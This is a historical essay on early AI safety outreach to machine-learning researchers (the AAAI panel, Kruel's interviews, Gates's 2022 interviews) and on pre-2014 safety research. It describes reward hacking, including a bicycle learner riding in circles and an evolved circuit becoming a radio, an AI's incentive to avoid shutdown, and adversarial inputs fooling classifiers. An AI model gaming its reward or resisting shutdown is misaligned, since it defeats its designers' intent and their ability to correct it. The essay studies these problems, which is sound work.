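McAllester's case complicates both sides of the argument about outreach. A senior ML researcher accepted the early community's most controversial premise in 2009, so the premise was not unthinkable in the field. But believing that a chain reaction was possible made him want to start one. The Singularity Institute's staff worried about this acceleration risk, although nothing suggests that he got the idea from them. He would have gained little from hearing again that AI might soon improve itself, so anyone who approached him would have needed to start with the argument about control.

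Horvitz was less certain than the interim report suggests. He told an interviewer that expecting one of the virtual receptionists he was then building to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. When asked whether that made the singularity ridiculous, he said no and that he had "mixed feelings".

In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) recalled that the panel's findings included disagreement about superintelligence and a need to study the specification, robustness and control of AI behaviour. He also listed a warning to prepare for a jump in what ML could do, but the interim report mentions no such jump. Many researchers had changed their minds about AI by 2016, so he may have remembered the panel as more far-sighted than it was. McAllester's comments to Fortnow date from 2009, though, so at least the disagreement about superintelligence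 was real.

Two days of discussion changed the views of Mitchell, one of the most senior people in ML, but left him concerned with a problem he could already see around him. He told The New York Times that he went in very optimistic about AI and sure that Kurzweil was far off in his predictions, and came out wanting to be more outspoken, mainly about the amount of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

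### What followed

The New York Times expected a report later in 2009, and Horvitz and Selman called their own report interim. No final report seems to have appeared. The abstract of Horvitz and Selman's 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* still describes the final report as not yet issued, and AAAI's page on the panel has only the interim report and the slides from the IJCAI briefing. There is also no sign that AAAI started a research programme on verification.

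The reprint came with replies from two readers. Itamar Arel, who worked on deep learning, wrote that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He attributed the panel's attitude to disappointment with the field's slow progress. Vinge, who was more relaxed, agreed with the panel about collaboration between people and machines. He saw no need for lone advocates, because more and more people would join the effort over time.

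The panel did lead to a hundred-year study of AI's effects, which Horvitz proposed to Stanford in early 2014, with a new group of experts reporting every five years. In a memo setting out its topics, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the study back to the AAAI panel. He wrote that there was much to do on safe behaviour using theorem proving, decision theory and program verification, and that this work would bear on the possible loss of control of intelligent machines. But he also asked whether premature anxiety about control might slow down or stop important research. This was the opposite of the Singularity Institute's earlier fear that discussing powerful AI would speed up its development.

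The first report of the new One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), changed little. It found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and dealt mostly with daily life in a North American city. Nine of the 25 AAAI panelists sat on its two committees.

In 2024, AAAI convened another panel on the future of the field, and seven members of the 2008 to 2009 panel took part. This time, AAAI (2025) included a chapter on ethics and safety and another on artificial general intelligence, and described ethics and safety as central themes at all major AI conferences.

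### Whether a proposal would have found takers

The panel can be read as evidence that AI researchers were not open to outreach about safety. Horvitz had gathered some of the best people in the field and asked them directly about loss of control, and after months of discussion most of them thought it very unlikely. Selman told The New Yorker that the mood was that it was all academic and "not going to happen". Oren Etzioni, another panelist, had explored such questions in a short paper many years earlier and decided that they were too remote to think about productively. The panelists didn't even act together on their own suggestion about verification. On that reading, if 25 established researchers with students and grants didn't pursue the suggestion, four employees of a small charity had little hope of getting them to do more.

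The panelists had rejected a forecast, but research on verification doesn't depend on one. In 2009, someone could have offered them a small problem in which a simulated robot learns by reinforcement to cross a room without entering areas the designer has forbidden. The research question is how to guarantee that the robot stays out of those areas, both while it is still learning and after someone rearranges the furniture. Computers of the time could have run the simulation easily, and a reviewer could have judged the result without any opinion about superintelligence. Researchers had already published work on safe behaviour, and the panel had reviewed some of it.

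The proposal would also have suited the Singularity Institute, which preferred proof. The panelists were thinking of more ordinary software, such as programs in cars and hospitals, but both groups wanted guarantees about systems that act on their own. Neither group seems to have noticed the overlap. The email to McAllester asked why the panel felt safe, which was a fair question, but it didn't offer a busy professor a problem to work on.

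The second reading seems closer to the truth, but it supports only a modest claim. Researchers often agree that a topic deserves more work and then go back to their own, and nobody is obliged to act on a line in a committee's report. Two or three of the 25 might have taken on a student if someone had brought them a good problem and some money. Those students would probably have become verification or robotics researchers with no particular interest in human extinction, unless the person who brought the problem had also stayed in touch and explained why it mattered.

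## Questions put to AI researchers in 2011 and 2012

In 2011, two years after the AAAI panel met at Asilomar, a LessWrong user named Alexander Kruel began emailing AI researchers to ask what they thought about risks from AI. He had no academic post and did not work for the Singularity Institute. Thirty-seven people answered, so his project is a small test of how experts responded when someone from the early AI risk community wrote to them.

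### Kruel's email

The template for Kruel's message is still on LessWrong. He addressed each recipient as "a noted expert" and said he wanted to learn how academics saw artificial general intelligence and its possible risks. He said that he was not a journalist and had no formal academic relationship, and that he was conducting an informal interview for a community blog. He offered further reading and then listed his questions.

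Kruel wrote first to Marvin Minsky, who never replied. He later contacted reinforcement learning researchers, the team that built IBM's quiz-show program Watson, the American military research agency DARPA, and various companies. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), which he published under the name XiXiDu, he reported that most of the experts had not yet responded and that a few had answered but asked him not to publish.

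The people who did answer included the mathematician Timothy Gowers. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, 27 of them gave predictions detailed enough for a later dataset. Ten of those 27 were AGI researchers, 13 worked on other kinds of AI, and four worked on neither. More than a third therefore came from the small group that already took AGI seriously.

Kruel asked by what year they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. Twenty people gave all three dates, and the medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Someone who started a doctorate in 2011 would be about fifty in 2035, so the typical respondent thought human-level AI was as likely as not to arrive within the working life of a current student. These twenty can't have been put off mainly by how far away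 it all was. (People who find the question silly don't usually fill in three dates, though.)

He also asked how likely it was that "badly done" AI would cause human extinction. Most respondents found this implausible. Pat Hayes, an AI researcher known for work on representing knowledge in logic, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous."

### Would any of them have taken on a student?

Kruel never asked researchers whether they would work on the problem or let a student work on it. His closest question, in the final version of his list, was how important it was to research the risks of an AI capable of radical self-modification before trying to build one. The replies therefore contain only hints about what the researchers would have done.

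Shane Legg gave the clearest yes, but he was already persuaded that AI was a serious risk. He had co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and, according to TIME, often talked to job applicants about the risks of AGI. He told Kruel that AI was his number one risk for the century and that far more money should go into reducing it. He thought abstract analysis would be "very shaky" until people understood AGI more concretely, although they could already do useful work on some theoretical issues. He believed the main obstacle was cultural, and that the serious study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until researchers expected AGI within their lifetimes.

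Schmidhuber's views are harder to interpret. He told Kruel that attempts to ensure that all AIs would be provably friendly "seem doomed", because once somebody published a recipe for self-improving AI, many users would give such AIs conflicting goals. He is unlikely to have set up a research programme on friendliness. But he had designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite serves its goals. A student in his laboratory could have used it to work on the Singularity Institute's question about self-rewriting programs, and Schmidhuber would have had no obvious reason to object.

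Michael Littman, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, and Larry Wasserman, a statistician who works on the theory of machine learning, matter more for this question because they were closer to mainstream ML. Both agreed to be interviewed, so a stranger with no credentials could get the attention of good researchers in the field. But asking Littman about the probability of extinction doesn't reveal whether he would have supervised a thesis on learning agents that exploit flaws in their reward.

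The best sign that a researcher could think extinction from AI unlikely and still support safety work is the reply of Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research and an emeritus professor at Stanford. Nilsson put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.01%. But he called LessWrong's goals "extremely important", thought awareness of the risks was too low, and wanted safety work to start at once with a little more money and grow as AGI came closer. He also named Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng as people whose work on learning was on the right track. Sorting the replies by probability of extinction would have put Nilsson among the sceptics. He was retired and could not have taken a student himself, but he knew almost everyone who could.

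Other replies were less promising. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, had been surprised that people weren't more concerned, but found the problems of AI so difficult that he wasn't worried for now. Peter Bentley of University College London thought a pot plant was more likely than AI to take over the world. One expert who answered anonymously already knew the Singularity Institute and considered its people thoughtful and highly intelligent, but naive about the nature of intelligence.

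### The complaints about the questions

Other LessWrong users worried that Kruel was doing harm. Paul Christiano, who later became one of the best-known researchers in AI safety, told him that some of his questions were "likely to make you seem uninformed". Christiano feared that these questions would mainly make researchers less receptive to serious arguments, and advised Kruel to shorten several of them and make the wording less loaded.

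Some of the questions were poorly worded. An early version defined "badly done" AI as any AGI that could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous". ML researchers almost never prove anything of the kind about their systems, so this definition covered practically any self-modifying AGI they might build. Another question was how quickly a human-level AI could make itself vastly superhuman if it ran at human speed with "a 100 GB Internet connection". Computer scientists would notice that a gigabyte is a unit of data, not speed.

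Kruel later added a question about whether the expert knew certain mathematical models of ideal AI, including the Gödel machine and Hutter's AIXI. One reader had proposed it partly to make ML researchers think beyond the systems they were used to. Another replied that even some of the more open-minded ML researchers thought AIXI was silly, and that asking the question would make Kruel look like an outsider.

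Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, objected to the emails themselves. He warned Kruel that a short unsolicited message can convey very little and that a bad first impression might interfere with later, more detailed discussion. He also pointed out that Bostrom's academic book on the subject was due the following year. Shulman was probably right about the emails, but the book came out in 2014, later than he had expected, which shows the problem with waiting for a better introduction.

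Kruel defended himself on LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* by pointing out that he had twice asked the LessWrong community to refine the questions and had revised them each time. The final versions were better. He had also asked the Singularity Institute for help with replies, and Muehlhauser had listed the interviews among useful things for volunteers to do. The institute had little reason to complain that an amateur was doing this badly, since it had not given the job to anyone else. One commenter had heard that the institute was quietly approaching some of the more influential AI groups itself, but named none of them.

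Readers also made a poor impression. The interviewed experts could see the comments under their answers, and one remarked, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

It's impossible to know how many people the emails put off, because most of those people didn't write back. Some who did write back used the occasion to reassure the public, as the AAAI panel had wanted. *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, an announcement from the Icelandic research institute IIIM, described the replies of Kristinn Thórisson and John Laird as helping to dispel misconceptions about AI.

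### Muehlhauser's dialogues

Muehlhauser began his own series in January 2012, much better prepared. He exchanged long letters with each researcher, opening with a list of statements they had already agreed on, such as that AGI was likely this century and would need careful effort to turn out well. But LessWrong Wiki's *Muehlhauser interview series on AGI* lists only three interviewees, Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang of Temple University, and Bill Hibbard, who all belonged to the AGI circle rather than mainstream ML research.

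The exchange with Wang went badly. In Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Muehlhauser used his first letter to ask what Wang thought of speeding up safety research and slowing down research on AI capabilities. Wang, who had spent his career on capabilities, replied that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down, and that people who don't know how to build an AGI have no chance of knowing how to make it safe. During the exchange, Muehlhauser asked him whether mankind should also vigorously pursue research on making bird flu deadlier. Wang expected researchers to learn safety by raising "baby AGIs", much as parents learn to bring up children.

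Muehlhauser mentioned only in his last letter that he had a list of open problems, most of which didn't require knowing how to build an AGI. One was how an AI could work out what people want, which ML researchers could have studied with the programs they had. Wang answered the next day that the dialogue had achieved its goal and that trying further to convince each other would waste time. The list might have worked better if Muehlhauser had opened with it. Several readers also disliked the tone, and one called a paragraph full of LessWrong jargon "squicky, alienating and potentially condescending".

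Hibbard, who already had a technical safety paper under review, was easier to talk to. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Muehlhauser said his biggest problem was a shortage of good researchers and asked Hibbard how to attract more. Hibbard thought the AGI conferences and their journal now offered respectable places to publish, and that young researchers would follow if more AI experts spoke publicly about the risks. Neither mentioned the ML conferences.

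Hibbard suggested an ML approach to the safety problem itself. He observed that linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, but programs that learned from large amounts of real text now did better. He expected learning to work better for human values too, since people can't write those down accurately either. Muehlhauser answered that nobody could build a friendly AI from a reinforcement learner or any other existing design. He may have been right about a superintelligence, but an ML researcher who read this would have concluded that the institute had no use for ML.

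Muehlhauser also proposed persuading a few key AGI scientists that safety mattered, hoping this would delay important discoveries by years or decades. He wanted to recruit safety researchers as well, but the two aims conflict, because a scientist who suspects that safety advocates want him to stop working is unlikely to let his students work with them.

### Ninety-seven conversations in 2022

A decade later, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, approached researchers directly with far better preparation. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, according to the project's website, *Interviews*. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and five on recommendation. The invitation came from a university and offered payment for discussing the benefits and risks of AI, without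 mentioning AI safety. Even so, Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference sample responded. At that rate, 92 interviews would take more than 1,800 invitations.

Gates presented two arguments in conversation and let people object. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates illustrated it with an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or causing side effects. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Of the 97 researchers, 55 called the first argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 55 said the same of the second. The first count overstates agreement, because 58 people also called that argument invalid at some point, so at least 16 must have said both.

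Gates, unlike Kruel, also asked about working on the problem. Of the 55 people with a recorded answer, 13 were potentially interested and three already worked on it. Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments, so the share of all ML researchers who were potentially interested was surely lower than 13 in 55. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive.

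Five or six months later Gates wrote to most of the participants again, and 82 answered. About half (42) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of those 12 were among the 13 who had expressed interest. Eleven of the 13 had answered the follow-up, and if they had acted at the same 25% rate as those who had said no, there would have been only about a 4% chance that none of them did. The numbers are too small to show that interest makes people less likely to act, but saying "I might work on this" was clearly a poor predictor of action. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2022), Gates tried to work out from the interviews who would be receptive, and found the process messy.

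Gates's results don't show that the same method would have worked in 2011. Gates introduced the subject by reminding people of AlexNet and of GPT-3, a language model that could write text and some code, neither of which existed in 2011. Three quarters of the researchers had also already heard of AI safety. Some of those who declined to work on the problem said that they would need to see examples of it in current systems, which is what defenders of the early community would predict. But the story about the AI chief executive doesn't depend on a working system, and Kruel could have told it.

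The two groups also differed in seniority. Kruel wrote mostly to established experts, many of them professors with decades of experience. Gates's sample had an estimated median age of 30 and included 38 doctoral students and only three full professors. Young researchers can change topic more easily, so some of the difference in openness may be due to age rather than the year or the questions. Subfield seems to have mattered too. About 70% of the reinforcement learning researchers accepted the first argument, compared with 43% of those in computer vision, with about 19 people in each group.

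The 2022 figures are most useful as a rough upper limit. With a good university's name, payment, a careful interviewer and impressive AI to discuss, one conversation led about 15% of those who answered the follow-up to do something new, which might have been as little as reading a few papers. In 2011 the share would probably have been lower, perhaps 5%, though this is a guess. A hundred good conversations might then have led five people to take a small step, and getting a hundred at Gates's response rate would have meant writing to a large part of the ML field. Approaching a few reinforcement learning groups with a specific problem would have taken less work.

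## Safety research that was published before 2014

AI conferences had been publishing safety research since at least 1994. Most of the people who wrote it thought they were working on robots, spam or faster learning, and hardly any of them mentioned a catastrophe. Their work still counts against one defense of the early AI risk community, which is that it had little to offer ML researchers because the systems of the time were too weak to support publishable safety research.

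*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which became a standard list of safety problems, offers a way to measure how much safety research was published before 2014. It describes five problems for ML researchers and reviews earlier work on each. The paper is about accidents, in which a system built for a task the designer had in mind does something harmful and unexpected. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot.

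### The five problems and their references

- Negative side effects: the designer rewards one task and forgets the rest of the world. The robot knocks over a vase because that gets the cleaning done faster.
- Reward hacking: the system finds a way to collect the reward without doing what the designer meant. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might disable its own camera.
- Scalable oversight: people can tell good work from bad, but checking is too expensive to do often. The robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, and nobody has time to answer a question about every object.
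- Safe exploration: a learning system has to try things out, and some experiments are disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the system meets conditions unlike those of its training and should notice that it is out of its depth. Habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Of the 170 works that Amodei and colleagues cite, 80 date from 2013 or earlier. Some works appear under several problems and others under none, so the rows below don't add up to those totals.

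| Problem | Works cited | Dated 2013 or earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 12 | 7 |
| Reward hacking | 26 | 10 |
| Scalable oversight | 10 | 5 |
| Safe exploration | 17 | 7 |
| Distributional shift | 63 | 40 |

Less safety research existed than these numbers suggest. At least ten of the 40 early works on distributional shift are econometrics or general statistics, and the oldest is Jerzy Neyman's 1923 paper on probability in agricultural experiments. A method that the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000 is a closer precursor. Suppose 90% of a program's training photographs show daytime scenes, but half the scenes it will be used on are at night. If the right answer for any given photograph stays the same, the program can correct for the difference by giving each night photograph a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each day photograph a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Amodei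 and colleagues object that nobody can test in advance whether the right answers will stay the same, so the method may fail without anyone noticing.

The earliest works that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites on the other problems are also only distantly related to them. For side effects, the earliest is a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes on the frame problem, the difficulty of telling a program everything that an action leaves unchanged. (Hayes is the researcher who told Kruel that extinction from AI was a ludicrous idea.) For reward hacking, it is Charles Goodhart's work on British monetary policy, the origin of the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For oversight, it is a 1993 NIPS paper by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in which programs delegate tasks to subordinate programs. For safe exploration, it is a 1998 textbook, cited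 for the ordinary and unsafe method of trying actions at random. The first cited work that offers a remedy is a 2005 paper by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on learning from an expert's demonstrations instead.

Amodei and colleagues also don't cite the best early example of reward hacking, the main theorem on how to avoid one kind of reward hacking, an early system that learned from human approval, or the first research on fooling spam filters.

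### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a program that learned to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A program that learns by trial and error rarely reaches a distant goal by accident, so designers often add small rewards for progress, which is called shaping. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward for the part of each lap that took it towards the goal.

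This was reward hacking, in a program that ran on 1998 computers. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a simple example. A rider starts at the first of four places in a row, with the goal just past the fourth. The rider loses 1 point for each move between places and gains 100 for the final move to the goal, so riding straight there earns −3 + 100 = 97. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 points for each move between places in the right direction, which raises the total for the straight ride to 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. But moving forward and then back now earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, and the rider can repeat this forever. After 107 such trips, it has more points than the straight ride would have earned, and it is still at the start.

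Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a kind of bonus that can't cause this. (This is the Stuart Russell who co-wrote the AI textbook.) The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be a rough estimate of progress. When the program moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the program has to wait for it. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a bonus of this form doesn't change which policies (rules for choosing actions) are best.

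In the bicycle example, suppose the four places have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also has 9, and γ = 1, so that delay doesn't reduce the value of a reward. A move forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a move back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus. The straight ride earns 106, 9 more than it did originally. Every other route from the start to the goal also gains exactly 9, the difference in potential between its two ends, so the best route does not change.

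The γ in the formula accounts for later rewards counting less. If γ = 0.9, moving from a place with potential 0 to one with potential 3 earns a bonus of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Moving back earns −3 one step later, which counts as 0.9 × −3 = −2.7 and cancels the bonus.

The general proof uses the same cancellation. Let Q(s, a) be the most reward the program can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. With the bonus, this becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted term is the same for every action, so it can't change which action is best. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a program with such a bonus learns exactly as if it had started with different first guesses about what its actions are worth. A bad first guess slows learning, but experience can correct it, which explains why the bonus is harmless.

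Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that lacked this form. Robot engineers still use the theorem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* presents it as a way to avoid a common problem with walking robots, which can learn to match the reference movements their designers reward instead of doing the task.

But a potential-based bonus preserves whatever behaviour was optimal under the original reward, so the theorem helps only a designer who got that reward right. The early AI risk community mostly feared that nobody would get it right. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a system that is told to minimise human suffering and might kill everyone to do so. Adding a potential-based bonus would not make that plan any less attractive to the system.

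Reward hacking also occurred outside reinforcement learning. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described how an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues use this as an example. By 2002, there was enough material for a short talk on machines that do what you asked for instead of what you wanted.

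### Learning what people want

If designers can't write down the right reward, a program might learn it from people. In 2000 Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour, assumes it is the best possible, and searches for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell wanted to use this to teach machines by demonstration and to work out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

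They first described every reward that fits. Suppose the person always takes action a₁ in situation s. A candidate reward passes if, for every other action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from there on. The condition requires the person's choice to lead to futures at least as good as those from any alternative. Songhwai Oh of Seoul National University still derives the 2000 paper's condition in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture for a 2026 course on robot learning.

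Far too many rewards fit the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the left of two doors may value what is behind the left and right doors at 1 and 0, or at 100 and 99. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because someone who doesn't care has no reason to choose differently. The shaping theorem adds to the problem. Adding a potential-based bonus to a reward doesn't change the best behaviour, so watching perfect behaviour can't reveal whether the bonus is there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem to describe all the changes to a reward that leave the best behaviour the same, and treats combining several kinds of evidence as one way to narrow down the candidates.

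Ng and Russell published their paper in 2000, ten years before the Singularity Institute suggested that an AI might learn human values by watching people and asking questions.

For a machine that asks questions, or at least accepts answers, there was Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). Their system, TAMER, let a person train a program by watching it and signalling approval or disapproval. It worked in three steps:

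1. The person reacts, and TAMER matches the reaction to what the program has just done.
2. TAMER fits a model that predicts how much approval each action would get in each situation.
3. The program takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

The program chooses each action without looking further ahead, because the trainer already considers long-term effects when judging it. Knox and Stone wanted to keep learning programs from making expensive mistakes in areas such as driving and investment, and to let people who couldn't program teach them. They weren't worried about AI getting out of control.

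The developers of today's chatbots use a similar arrangement. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to score well with the reward model. TAMER looks more like this method than any other early research does, but it may not be a direct ancestor. Amodei and Christiano helped to develop the modern method in 2017, but when they and their colleagues discussed learning rewards from human feedback in 2016, they cited a 2014 robotics paper and not Knox and Stone. People may have had the idea more than once. If so, TAMER would still be evidence against the claim that nobody could have worked on it in 2009, but the case that TAMER gave later researchers a head start would be weaker.

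The influence of inverse reinforcement learning on later safety research is clearer, because Russell, who co-wrote the 2000 paper on it, continued the work. By 2016 he and his colleagues had developed it into a theory in which a person and a machine work together towards the person's goals, and had applied the theory to machines that let people switch them off. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, cites the 2000 paper.

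### Rules against doing harm

Weld and Etzioni (1994) came closer to the early community's concerns than any of these, six years before the Singularity Institute was founded. They named their paper *The First Law of Robotics*, after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and subtitled it "a call to arms". They expected society to reject autonomous agents unless researchers found "some credible means of making them safe".

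"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)," a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, describes a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. It also describes a robot that repairs a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint to classical planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting point to a goal. Under dont-disturb(C), every instance of condition C that is true at the start must still be true after each action. Under restore(C), the agent may violate C temporarily if it restores it by the end. For example, it may uncompress a file to read it if it compresses the file again afterward. If a human order conflicts with these constraints,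 the agent must still obey dont-disturb, but it may violate restore to carry out the order.

Suppose the constraint is that every document must exist either on the disk or on a backup tape. When a possible plan includes deleting a file called paper.tex, the planner checks the deletion's effects against the constraint and detects that the only copy would disappear. It can copy the file to tape first, or it can look for another way to free space. If there is no other way, it refuses the order. The check takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

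The method depends on three strong assumptions: the agent knows everything relevant about the starting point, only the agent changes the world, and every action has a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this and ended with a list of questions, the most important being how to manage without those assumptions. Somebody also has to think of the constraints. Amodei and colleagues wanted to avoid that because no designer can list everything an agent should leave undisturbed, and one of their suggestions was a general penalty for changing the environment. They pointed out that a robot with the simplest such penalty would also try to stop people from changing anything. That problem did not arise for Weld and Etzioni because there was nobody else in their agent's world.

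The call to arms had little effect. Pynadath and Tambe described *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001) as a response to it, but that paper appeared seven years later, at a workshop. Of all the early research, Weld and Etzioni's technique comes closest to a dead end, because their planner checked a list of effects that a neural network doesn't provide. Their disk example remains more relevant than the technique, because people now let AI agents run commands on their computers and commonly worry that an agent will delete the wrong files to free up space.

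Etzioni, Tambe and Ng all sat on the AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009. At least three of the 25 panelists had therefore published research on avoiding harm or inferring goals years before Horvitz asked the panel about losing control of AI, and they did not need to be persuaded that such research was respectable.

### Exploring without getting stuck

In 2012 ICML accepted a paper on how a robot can learn its way around without doing anything it can't undo, a problem very similar to the one that someone could have offered the panel. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) starts from a weakness in standard methods, which send a learning program wherever it has been least often. These methods come with a proof that the program will eventually learn what it needs, but the proof assumes that the program can always get from any situation to any other. That assumption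 fails for a helicopter, which can't go anywhere after it crashes.

Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety as being able to come home. Imagine that someone recalls the robot at an unpredictable moment. Let B be 1 if it then gets back to its starting point and 0 if it doesn't. A policy for exploring is δ-safe if there is some policy for returning such that

E[B] ≥ δ.

E is the average over the moment of recall, chance, and everything unknown to the robot about its surroundings. With δ = 0.8, the robot must have at least an 80% chance of getting home.

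The definition requires a single plan for returning that works with probability at least δ, which is stricter than requiring that a way back exists. Suppose a robot could enter a valley whose only exit is equally likely to be to the north or to the south, and a wrong turn would strand it. Any single plan for returning has only a 50% chance of working, so entering the valley fails the test at δ = 0.8. Moldovan and Abbeel also showed that a list of forbidden places or actions isn't enough, because the same step can be safe as part of one plan and unsafe as part of another.

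Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. The paper therefore uses a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The program plans with its average estimate of how the world works and subtracts a penalty wherever it is unsure. It first finds the best way home from every situation, and then the most informative exploration that keeps the way home open. Any policy that meets the stricter condition is safe, but the program also rejects some safe policies. In tests that included simulated Martian terrain, it explored better than standard methods.

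Other researchers built on this work. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause simulated a rover near a crater that it could not climb out of. One version avoided dangerous ground but did not check whether it could return, and it soon reached a spot with no safe next move. Another checked only whether it could return, and wrongly classified every location as one it could get back from. Their method checked both and explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach.

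Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. The research grew without help from people worried about superintelligence, because robots are expensive and engineers want to avoid breaking them. Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety as being able to go back. They worked with grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, and an AI agent on the internet has no such map, so later researchers could reuse the definition more easily than the algorithm.

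### Inputs chosen to fool a classifier

ML researchers who built spam filters faced opponents who were trying to make those filters fail. Almost all methods for learning from data assumed that the source of the data would not react to the program, but a spammer who notices that a filter blocks a certain word will misspell it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that the only remedy at the time was to rebuild the filter by hand repeatedly.

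In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer looks for the best way to get a message past the filter, and the filter predicts that move and classifies messages accordingly. In their spam experiments, this could do far better than a filter trained in the standard way, but they assumed that the spammer knows exactly how the filter works. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a simple filter to get past it. Both papers appeared at KDD, the leading conference on data mining.

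In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that the neural networks that had just become popular could be made to misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. They started with photographs that a network classified correctly and had a computer search for such changes, and the search usually succeeded. Spammers had been exploiting the particular words that a filter relied on. The new result was stranger because it suggested that networks which seemed to recognise objects as people do were relying on something else.

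Amodei and colleagues connected this to reward hacking. If a program is rewarded when a neural network judges a room to be clean, some strange picture may make the network report a perfectly clean room, and the program has a strong incentive to find that picture. This is close to Yudkowsky and Hibbard's argument about smiley faces. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune published experimental evidence for this argument, which had been missing. They produced images that meant nothing to people but that neural networks labelled with great confidence, and the main computer vision conference accepted the paper. KDD's two papers suggest that reviewers would have been open to a small version of this experiment in 2006.

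### Papers written from worry about advanced AI

Only six of the 80 early works that Amodei and colleagues cite came from the early AI risk community or from AGI researchers with similar concerns, and none of the six appeared at an ML conference. Three appeared at the AGI conference or in its journal. The others were Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, an FHI technical report, and a web post in which Stuart Armstrong of FHI asked for help with the mathematics of "reduced impact".

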